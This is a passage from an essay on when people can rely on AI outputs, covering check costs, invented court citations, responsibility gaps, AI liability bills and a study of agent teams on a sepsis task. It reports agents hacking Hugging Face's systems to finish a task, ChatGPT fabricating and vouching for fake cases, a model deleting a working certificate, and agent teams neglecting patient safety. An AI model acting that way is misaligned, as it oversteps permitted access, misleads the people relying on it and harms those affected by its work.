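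*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), by Marchal, Chan and colleagues, mainly at Google DeepMind, sets out similar requirements for AI systems that pursue knowledge on their own and influence what people believe. In their view, such a system's outputs are justified as long as it reliably tracks the truth, even if it doesn't understand truth. They want developers to demonstrate competence in each domain before wide deployment, and to keep testing it as the facts change. They also want systems to be honest about their limits and to make claims that others can prove wrong, including by stating when a conclusion would no longer hold. For example, the importer's model might add to its answer that the code applies only if the fabric is mostly cotton, which the manager could check on the label.

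Reading the label is an independent check, unlike reading the model's explanation. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge evidence that the mere presence of an explanation can give people misplaced confidence. A citation also adds little support for an answer until someone opens the source, but *Epistemic Alignment* (2025) reports that citations made users trust an answer more even when the citations were randomly generated.

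Few users can do all this testing themselves. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that we can assess the reliability of such beliefs only by considering who uses the system and what is ethically at stake, and that this typically requires institutions to divide the work. Scientists rely on one another's results partly because they trust their colleagues to answer for their tools. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that opaque AI makes this trust difficult because nobody can fully grasp how such a system reaches its results. Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, disagrees, arguing that a colleague can vouch for the tests she ran, as doctors could vouch for aspirin before they knew how it worked, though such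 a guarantee covers only the kinds of cases she tested.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Machine-checked proofs are the clearest case in which it doesn't matter whether the source knows anything. Someone writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, such as Lean. A small part of the Lean program, called the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps. This check doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof. A computer has checked OpenAI's proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down, so mathematicians can rely on it without deciding whether the 10,000 agents knew what they were doing, or who deserves the credit.

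The proof checker's kernel has to work, but it is small and many people have examined it. A mistake in the definitions is a greater danger. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone defined "prime" so that it covered every odd number, the formal version would be trivial, since 10 is 1 + 9 and 12 is 1 + 11. The computer would accept the proof, but the proof would show nothing about Goldbach's conjecture. A person who understands the problem therefore has to read the definitions and the theorem, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

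People may want more from a proof than confirmation that it is correct. *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (Schliesser, 2026) discusses the mathematician Terence Tao's worry that AI systems reach an answer without the process of searching for it, including the dead ends from which mathematicians used to learn. Tao has also asked how comfortable people would be with an AI-produced cancer treatment that had a formal certificate and had passed a large clinical trial, if no human understood how it was found. *Verification Is Not Knowledge* (Hullman, 2026) reports critics' reply that a dying patient would of course welcome it.

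The critics seem right about that patient, if she resembles the people in the trial. But if nobody understands how the drug works, her doctor will find it much harder to judge whether it is safe for a child, or with a medicine that nobody in the trial was taking. A lack of understanding limits the cases in which people can reasonably rely on something, but it doesn't make all reliance unreasonable.

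Suppose a shopkeeper asks a model to summarise a 60-page lease, and the summary leaves out a clause that lets the landlord end the lease at a month's notice. Nothing in the summary looks wrong. To find the omission she would have to read the lease, which is the work she wanted to avoid. The changed numbers in DELEGATE-52's documents were hard to notice for a similar reason. Checking the proof takes little effort and catches almost every error in the reasoning, whereas only a laborious check of the lease summary catches much.

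### When a check is worth its cost

Schliesser treats a system's opacity as partly a practical matter, a trade-off between the benefit of its output and the cost of monitoring how it got there. We can make a similar trade-off precise for checking the output. Let p be the probability that an output is wrong, c the chance that a check catches the error if there is one, L the loss from an error that nobody catches, and K the cost of the check. Without a check, the expected loss is pL. With one, it is K + p(1 − c)L. The check is therefore worth making when

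p × c × L > K

If the importer's model is wrong 2% of the time and a customs broker would catch 90% of its errors, then

0.02 × 0.9 × 10,000 = 180

and the manager should pay the broker up to 180 euros to check a code. This assumes that correcting an error costs nothing once someone has found it, and that the broker never changes a correct code to a wrong one.

The same rule explains Brown's examples without our having to decide whether the people in them know. If there is one chance in 10,000 that the surgeon has misremembered which kidney to remove, and we put the harm at a million euros, checking the notes is worth nearly 100 euros and takes a minute. On Hawthorne and Stanley's approach, anything she knows has a probability of 1, so if she knows which kidney to remove, checking is worth nothing to her. They can avoid this result if the high stakes mean that she doesn't know.

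The value of a check depends heavily on the circumstances:

| Circumstances | Calculation | Most a check is worth (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.02 × 0.9 × 10,000 | 180 |
| The firm can correct a wrong code later for 300 euros | 0.02 × 0.9 × 300 | 5.40 |
| The model is really wrong 10% of the time | 0.10 × 0.9 × 10,000 | 900 |
| The checker is a copy of the same model and catches only 30% of its errors | 0.02 × 0.3 × 10,000 | 60 |
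| The firm will use the same code for 1,000 identical shipments | 0.02 × 0.9 × 10,000,000 | 180,000 |

When people can easily undo a mistake and will notice it in time, they have little reason to check in advance. When they can't undo it, even the full calculation may understate what a check is worth. A loss of ten million euros would bankrupt a small importer, and a bankrupt firm has no later shipments over which to average its losses. The importer should pay more for a check than the calculation suggests, for the same reason that people buy insurance that costs more than they can expect to get back on average.

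When a model's errors are correlated, a second opinion from the same model is less useful because it tends to miss what the first one missed, but it becomes very useful to check one case out of many that would share the same fault. If the model chose a code separately for each of 1,000 unrelated shipments, the manager would expect about 20 errors, and she would learn little about the others by checking one. If the 1,000 shipments are identical, she will probably have no errors, but there is a 2% chance that every declaration is wrong, and one check will usually reveal it.

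A measured error rate is a safer source for p than the model's own stated confidence. If that confidence is poorly calibrated, it can mislead the manager as badly as GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's forecasts about conjectures would have misled a mathematician. The model's doubts may help her decide which codes to check, even if the stated percentages are wrong. Suppose it marks 20 of 100 codes as doubtful, and these contain 80% of the errors. The error rate is then 8% among the doubtful codes and 0.5% among the rest, so a check is worth 720 euros on a doubtful code and 45 on any other. If the broker charges 100 euros per check, the manager should send the broker only the doubtful ones. If the model's doubts are unrelated to its errors, she should send them all.

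People probably overestimate c more often than p, because a check can feel thorough and catch very little. *Computers can help us to do science* (Stevance, 2026) describes how NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted papers containing more than 100 made-up citations. Expert reviewers had read those papers, but searching for each title would have taken less work and caught nearly all of the fakes. The manager can estimate c by slipping codes she knows are wrong into the broker's pile and counting how many are corrected, though the model's real errors may be harder to spot than the ones she planted.

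She also has to compare using the model with having the broker choose the codes. Suppose the broker would choose each code from scratch for 400 euros and get 1% of them wrong. The average cost per shipment, including mistakes, would be 500 euros. Using the model and paying the broker 100 euros to check each code would cost about 120, plus the small cost of running the model. It would then be reasonable to rely on the model even if it knows nothing about customs.

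For the shopkeeper with the lease, the same reasoning favours the sceptic's advice. If an important omission is as likely as a wrong code and would cost her as much, she faces an expected loss of 200 euros. Reading through the summary might catch one omission in 20, which would only reduce the expected loss to 190 euros. If losing the shop would ruin her, she should pay a solicitor to read the lease.

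## Who is responsible for work delegated to a model

A solicitor who reads the shopkeeper's lease has a better chance of finding the clause, and if he misses it, she can demand an explanation and claim against his insurance. If a model misses it and she complains, it will apologise, but it can't compensate her for losing the shop.

"Giving responsibility" to a model can mean assigning it a task, giving it authority to decide, or making it answerable, meaning that others can properly ask it to give reasons for what was done. A lawyer who uses a model to draft a court filing can hand over the task and the authority, but she remains answerable.

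In 2023 Steven Schwartz, a lawyer in New York, used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca. ChatGPT produced several court decisions that did not exist. Schwartz asked it whether one of them was real, and it replied that it was. He wasn't admitted to practise in the court hearing the case, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing without checking the citations. The judge, P. Kevin Castel, fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing inherently improper in using AI for help, but said that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. He also criticised the two lawyers for standing by the cases after the court questioned whether they existed.

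Schwartz gave ChatGPT a task, and because nobody checked its work, the lawyers in effect also delegated to it the choice of which precedents the court would see. A firm today could go further and let an agent submit filings without anyone seeing them first. Schwartz had already asked ChatGPT where the cases came from, but Castel summoned the lawyers to explain it.

The sceptic's conclusion that people should not give models responsibility for consequential tasks is therefore ambiguous, because "responsibility" can mean the task, the authority to decide, or answerability for the result. Whether to give a model the task or the authority depends on how often it goes wrong and which mistakes a check would catch. Answerability doesn't depend on this, since LoDuca would have had to answer for the filing even if ChatGPT made such a mistake only once in 10,000 times. If Quattrociocchi and colleagues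 mean answerability, they are plausibly right that people cannot delegate responsibility to models, but it doesn't follow that a lawyer shouldn't let a model write her first draft.

### Control and knowledge

Since Aristotle, philosophers have usually held that people are responsible for something only if they had some control over it and knew what they were doing. A man who knocks over a vase during a seizure lacks control. A nurse who gives the wrong drug from a mislabelled bottle lacks knowledge, though we might still blame her if she should have noticed the label. Several parties can meet both conditions to some degree. Suppose a filing today contains an invented precedent:

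| Party | Control | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| The model | It produced the citation and could have declined to | It may be unable to tell the invented case from a real one |
| The lawyer (user) | She could look up every case before signing | She knows, or should know, that models invent cases |
| The law firm (deploying organisation) | It chose the tool and decides how much time lawyers have for checking | It can see how often the tool has failed across many filings |
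| The developer | It trained the model and can make it decline more often | It can measure the error rate but knows nothing of this filing |

The people involved are responsible if they knew, or should have known, about the risk, even if none of them knew that this particular case was fake. Schwartz said he hadn't realised that ChatGPT could make up cases, which was a better excuse in 2023 than it would be now.

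Later courts have been just as unwilling to let lawyers shift the blame to others. In 2025 the High Court in London considered a case in which 18 of the 45 precedents cited did not exist. The claimant had done the research himself with AI tools and accepted the blame. The judges still referred his solicitor to the profession's regulator, and called it extraordinary that a lawyer had relied on his client for legal research. Later that year a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from cases were made up. It refused to award costs to the other side, whose lawyers hadn't noticed the fake citations either.

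An organisation that deploys a model can also be held responsible. A chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for the airline's bereavement discount after his trip, but according to another page of the site, he had to apply beforehand. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia described the airline as arguing, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The decision was in a small claim and doesn't bind other courts. Neither the tribunal nor the courts that dealt with invented citations had to decide whether a machine knew anything.

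### What a model would need besides knowledge

Even if the sceptics are wrong and a model knows the law, that alone wouldn't make it responsible for a filing. A passenger who knows the driver is about to hit a cyclist isn't responsible for the crash if she can't prevent it. A five-year-old may know that he broke the neighbour's window, but it is his parents who apologise and pay.

The boy lacks several things we expect of someone who answers for what they do, including the ability to weigh reasons, moral ones among them, and act on them. Models have some of this ability, but it is unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, removed a working security certificate after a false accusation, although it had acknowledged that this would disable secure connections. People who answer for their work have to defend it when they were right as well as admit mistakes, and a model that accepts blame too easily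 can't be relied on to do both.

Whoever answers for the work must also have done it, or at least be able to find out what happened. A new session with the same model may have no record of the filing. When dozens of copies of Claude worked on Bun at once, it would have been hard to say which should answer for a fault, or whether they counted as one agent. A person who answers for the work can also make amends, or lose money or a licence.

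The law can supply some of this artificially. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can confer separately. Under maritime law, a claimant can sue a ship itself, and a court can have the ship seized and sold to pay for the harm it caused. This arrangement exists because shipowners are often far away or hidden behind shell companies, not because anyone thinks the ship is conscious. Leibo and colleagues suggest something similar for an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and outlives its owner. If the agent caused harm, a court could seize its funds or halt its software.

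So a legal system could make a model liable even if the model knew nothing. This might be the best way for victims to recover money when an agent has no owner. Ships are useful defendants because they are worth a lot of money, but a company could put a risky agent in a separate legal entity that has almost none. If that let the company avoid liability, victims would be worse off.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

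In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn would sometimes do harm for which nobody was responsible. We can set out his argument as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and predict its behaviour.
2. Nobody can sufficiently control or predict a machine that learns.
3. The machine itself is not responsible.
4. So when such a machine does harm, there may be nobody who is responsible.

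Few people would now say that the machine is responsible. Matthias's claim about prediction is harder to assess. He had in mind machines that keep learning during use, whereas a language model's weights stay the same from one conversation to the next. Its developer still can't predict every answer it will give, but the importer's manager could know that about two customs codes in 100 would be wrong without knowing which ones.

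People don't usually need to predict a particular harm to be responsible for it. A woman who keeps a tiger in her garden can't predict whom it will bite, but she is responsible if it bites the postman. The first premise is false if it requires people to predict the particular harm. If it only requires them to be aware of that kind of risk, it is plausible, but then the second premise is false for most harms that models cause. The argument seems to work only for kinds of harm that nobody had reason to expect, and these become rarer as people learn how models fail.

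Responsibility gaps can also arise without any machine. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, count someone as responsible for an outcome only if they could have prevented it whatever anyone else did. In many US states, a clemency board and the governor must both support a prisoner's petition to stop an execution. If both refuse and the prisoner turns out to be innocent, neither is responsible by this definition, because neither could have saved him alone. Most of us would blame both, which suggests that the definition is too narrow and that some apparent gaps may result only from how responsibility is defined.

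### Whether a gap matters, and what could fill it

Peter Königs questioned in 2022 whether responsibility gaps are a real problem. On this view, societies already cope with harms that are nobody's fault, such as lightning strikes, and existing institutions can handle the cases that remain. For example, since 1988 a fund in the United States has compensated people injured by certain vaccines without requiring them to prove fault. A similar fund could pay the victims of an accident that no developer or user could have foreseen.

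But companies profit from agents and decide where to use them, which is not true of lightning. If a company could escape blame by delegating a decision to an agent, it would have a reason to delegate the decisions it least wanted to defend. A fund that paid for the harm would not remove that reason unless the companies that caused the most harm also paid the most into it.

Compensation also can't replace an explanation. In 2021, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguished four responsibility gaps. Suppose a city's welfare office uses a model to review claims, and the model wrongly stops a woman's housing benefit. The table shows how the gaps apply to her case, with suggested remedies.

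| Gap | What might be missing | A possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Nobody did anything bad enough to deserve blame | Repay her without looking for a culprit |
| Moral accountability | The official in charge can't explain the decision to her | Require an official to have reasons for each refusal before it takes effect |
| Public accountability | Voters and auditors can't find out how the office decides | Publish error rates and allow outside audits |
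| Active responsibility | Staff and suppliers don't think that preventing mistakes is their job | Give a named person the duty, and the time, to check |

If the office repaid the woman promptly, it would deal with one of these problems but might hide the others. The next claimant might then lose a benefit for the same reason.

### Taking responsibility before the agent acts

Another reply to Matthias is that people can take responsibility in advance. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of her messages an hour. If she approved every message, she would lose the benefit of having an agent, but if she only looked at overall patterns, she could miss a serious breach of confidence.

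They propose that she set the terms before the agent starts work, including which results are confidential, what it may promise to journalists, and when it must stop and ask her. Afterwards she would inspect its records and revise the rules. Managers do something similar when they delegate to people, but a human assistant also picks up much of what matters through training and conversation. A manager can learn something by asking whether the assistant sees why confidentiality matters. Baum and colleagues warn that conversation may not change how an agent is disposed to act, so its principal has to state her expectations explicitly. The potemkin experiments support this warning, since a model that explained confidentiality perfectly might still breach it.

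If the agent leaks a colleague's unpublished result, the head of the group owes the colleague an explanation, even if her rules were sensible and she did nothing wrong. Baum and colleagues call this strict moral answerability, and it doesn't imply that she deserves blame. She is answerable because she had the opportunity to take precautions beforehand, whether or not she could control or predict the particular message.

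This seems the best reply to Matthias, provided the opportunity was real. Suppose the welfare office gave a junior employee 30 seconds to approve each of the model's refusals. She signed the decision that stopped the woman's benefit, but she had little chance to prevent the mistake. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. The managers who set the limit had a better opportunity to take precautions, so they should answer for the mistake instead.

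### A proof that accountability must fail

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, go further than Matthias. They argue that once AI systems are autonomous enough, no acceptable way of assigning responsibility to individuals exists. They divide responsibility for each outcome into shares among the people and AI systems involved, and require that:

- anyone with a share made a causal difference to the outcome
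- nobody's share is greater than the probability of the outcome, given what they did and knew
- at least one share is more than trivial
- the shares add up to 1

They apply these conditions to loops in which people and AI systems influence one another. For example, a diagnostic model advises a treatment model, which advises a doctor, whose findings go back to the diagnostic model. They measure each system's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1: how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and how independently of her it forms its beliefs. Let A be the lowest result in the loop and n the number of members in the smallest such loop. They argue that for some outcomes of the loop, no member can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − A. The shares can then add up to at most n(1 − A), which is less than 1 when

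A > 1 − 1/n

In a loop of three, the limit on autonomy (A) is about 0.67. If A is 0.7, the shares of responsibility add up to at most 0.9, so at least a tenth is left unassigned. More audits won't help unless they make the systems less autonomous.

The rule that caps each share of responsibility at the probability of the outcome is hard to accept. Suppose a man loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, fires at a stranger and kills him. The chance of this was one in six, so under the rule the man's share can't be more than a sixth. Nobody else caused the death, so five sixths of the responsibility is left over, even though the case involves no AI and no loop. We would normally hold him wholly responsible, because he knew the risk and had no right to impose it. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that acceptable assignments always exist below their limit, but their proof assumes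 that the members' probabilities add up to at least 1, which isn't true here.

Their calculation also starts with a system that is already running, so the people who built it or chose to use it can count as having made no difference to what happens inside the loop. If Baum and colleagues are right, these people are answerable because of those earlier choices.

Shares of responsibility also don't have to add up to 1. Castel made Schwartz, LoDuca and their firm jointly and severally liable, so the court could have collected the whole $5,000 from any of them. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge this doctrine and accept that the impossibility disappears if it is enough that the group as a whole caused the outcome.

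They also don't show that any real system is beyond the limit. A is 0.175 in their hospital example and 0.621 in their financial trading example, both below 0.67. They chose these figures for illustration, and they tested the theory on 3,000 randomly generated systems, which can only show that the mathematics is consistent. They do say that naming a human overseer who has no influence on the outcome is a bad way to close a gap, and the employee with 30 seconds per refusal is close to being such an overseer.

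### Who should pay

In 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to a note by the law firm Dickinson Wright, *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an internal research model was mainly responsible for the activity and had resorted to hacking to solve a hard task. California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over the attacks, according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. It is fairly clear that OpenAI should answer for them, because it both built and ran the agents. When one company builds an agent and another runs it, each can blame the other.

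Companies already try to settle this by contract. Dickinson Wright reports that one major provider's terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term may decide which of the two companies ultimately bears the cost, but a third party whose data the agent destroyed never agreed to it.

Members of the US Congress have proposed several answers, none of which is law. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act in October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would cover those who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. It would also cover developers who knew, or had reason to know, what their agents could do and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. These requirements are close to the traditional conditions for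 responsibility, knowledge and control, but the bill applies them to people and companies, not to the agent.

The draft SAFE AI Act of December 2026 would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this an ambitious liability regime. Developers could no longer use the excuse that nobody had told the model to do harm. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

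Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026) describes a draft bill that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March. The bill would instead make developers and deployers who both contributed to a harm jointly and severally liable, so the victim could recover the full amount from either. A deployer that substantially modified a system would count as its developer. Contract terms that unreasonably limited liability would have no effect.

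Victims can also sue under existing law, but they usually have to show that the developer was careless, which is difficult when nobody can explain what the model did. Ramakrishnan proposes in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that if a model does something closely resembling a crime or a deliberate wrong, the victim should be able to take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. Ramakrishnan also warns that the threat of lawsuits may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. A rule that covers what developers had reason to know, as in Hawley and Murphy's bill, weakens the incentive to avoid investigating but probably doesn't remove it.

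### Who should explain

Liability gives victims money, but sometimes people mainly want someone who understands the work. *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* (Feige, 2026) observes that a growing number of works as good as papers at the main conferences in theoretical computer science are now produced almost entirely by AI tools. One of those conferences, STOC, has adopted experimental rules for 2027. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, its program committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but every submission needs a video of an author explaining the work. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and nobody may submit more than five.

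The video is meant to show that at least one author could explain to a reader why a method works and whether it would solve a related problem. An author therefore needs this knowledge to be answerable for the work, whether or not the model has it.

A video has the same weakness as an exam when used to test understanding, because someone could read out a script that a model wrote. Live questions would be harder to prepare for, but they would take far more of the reviewers' time.

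### When nobody in a team checks

Having many people who could prevent a harm doesn't make prevention more likely. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard someone apparently having a seizure over an intercom. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility.

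*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in teams of AI agents. In one task, agents had to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to choose between saving money and saving lives. The test group had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients at $4,000 each, which alone would bring the average cost across the group to $1,080 per patient.

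The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, one of which managed the work and divided it among eight programmers. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's did. The difference was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only one to five points for two less capable models. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview's gap was three points, the smallest of the five models. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how well the model does alone, or from how the team does on another task.

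Agents in the sepsis teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients, and try to fix it once they had noticed. Each tended to stay within its own part of the work, which is often what users want from an agent, but this meant that no agent looked after the work as a whole. The table shows how much each arrangement improved on the ordinary team, averaged over the models, and how much of that improvement was associated with more testing, noticing and fixing.

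| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 32 | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, with the job of making sure the whole program was safe and permission to change any file. The safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing the work, set out what the program had to achieve. The document hardly affected how often agents tested the program, and seems to have worked by making them more cautious. Combining the safety lead and the safety document was the most reliable arrangement in both tasks. The improvement with the group chat could have been due to chance. On the sepsis task, having agents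 review one another's work didn't reliably help, and neither did telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety.

The evidence for this explanation is good but not conclusive. The researchers did not randomly assign which runs would test the finished program, so runs with more testing may also have been more careful in other ways. Another Claude model judged from the records who had tested what and who had noticed what. In the news task, testing, noticing and fixing consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. Srinivasan and colleagues studied only Claude models. They also took the single agent's choice as the standard, although a hospital with very little money might reasonably make a different trade-off.

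Someone who delegates work to a team of agents should give one of them the job of checking the whole result and the authority to change it. That agent would still not be answerable for the result. If a program sent a patient with sepsis home and he died, his family would be entitled to an explanation from someone at the hospital. That person would need to know how the program weighed his life against the cost of treating him.
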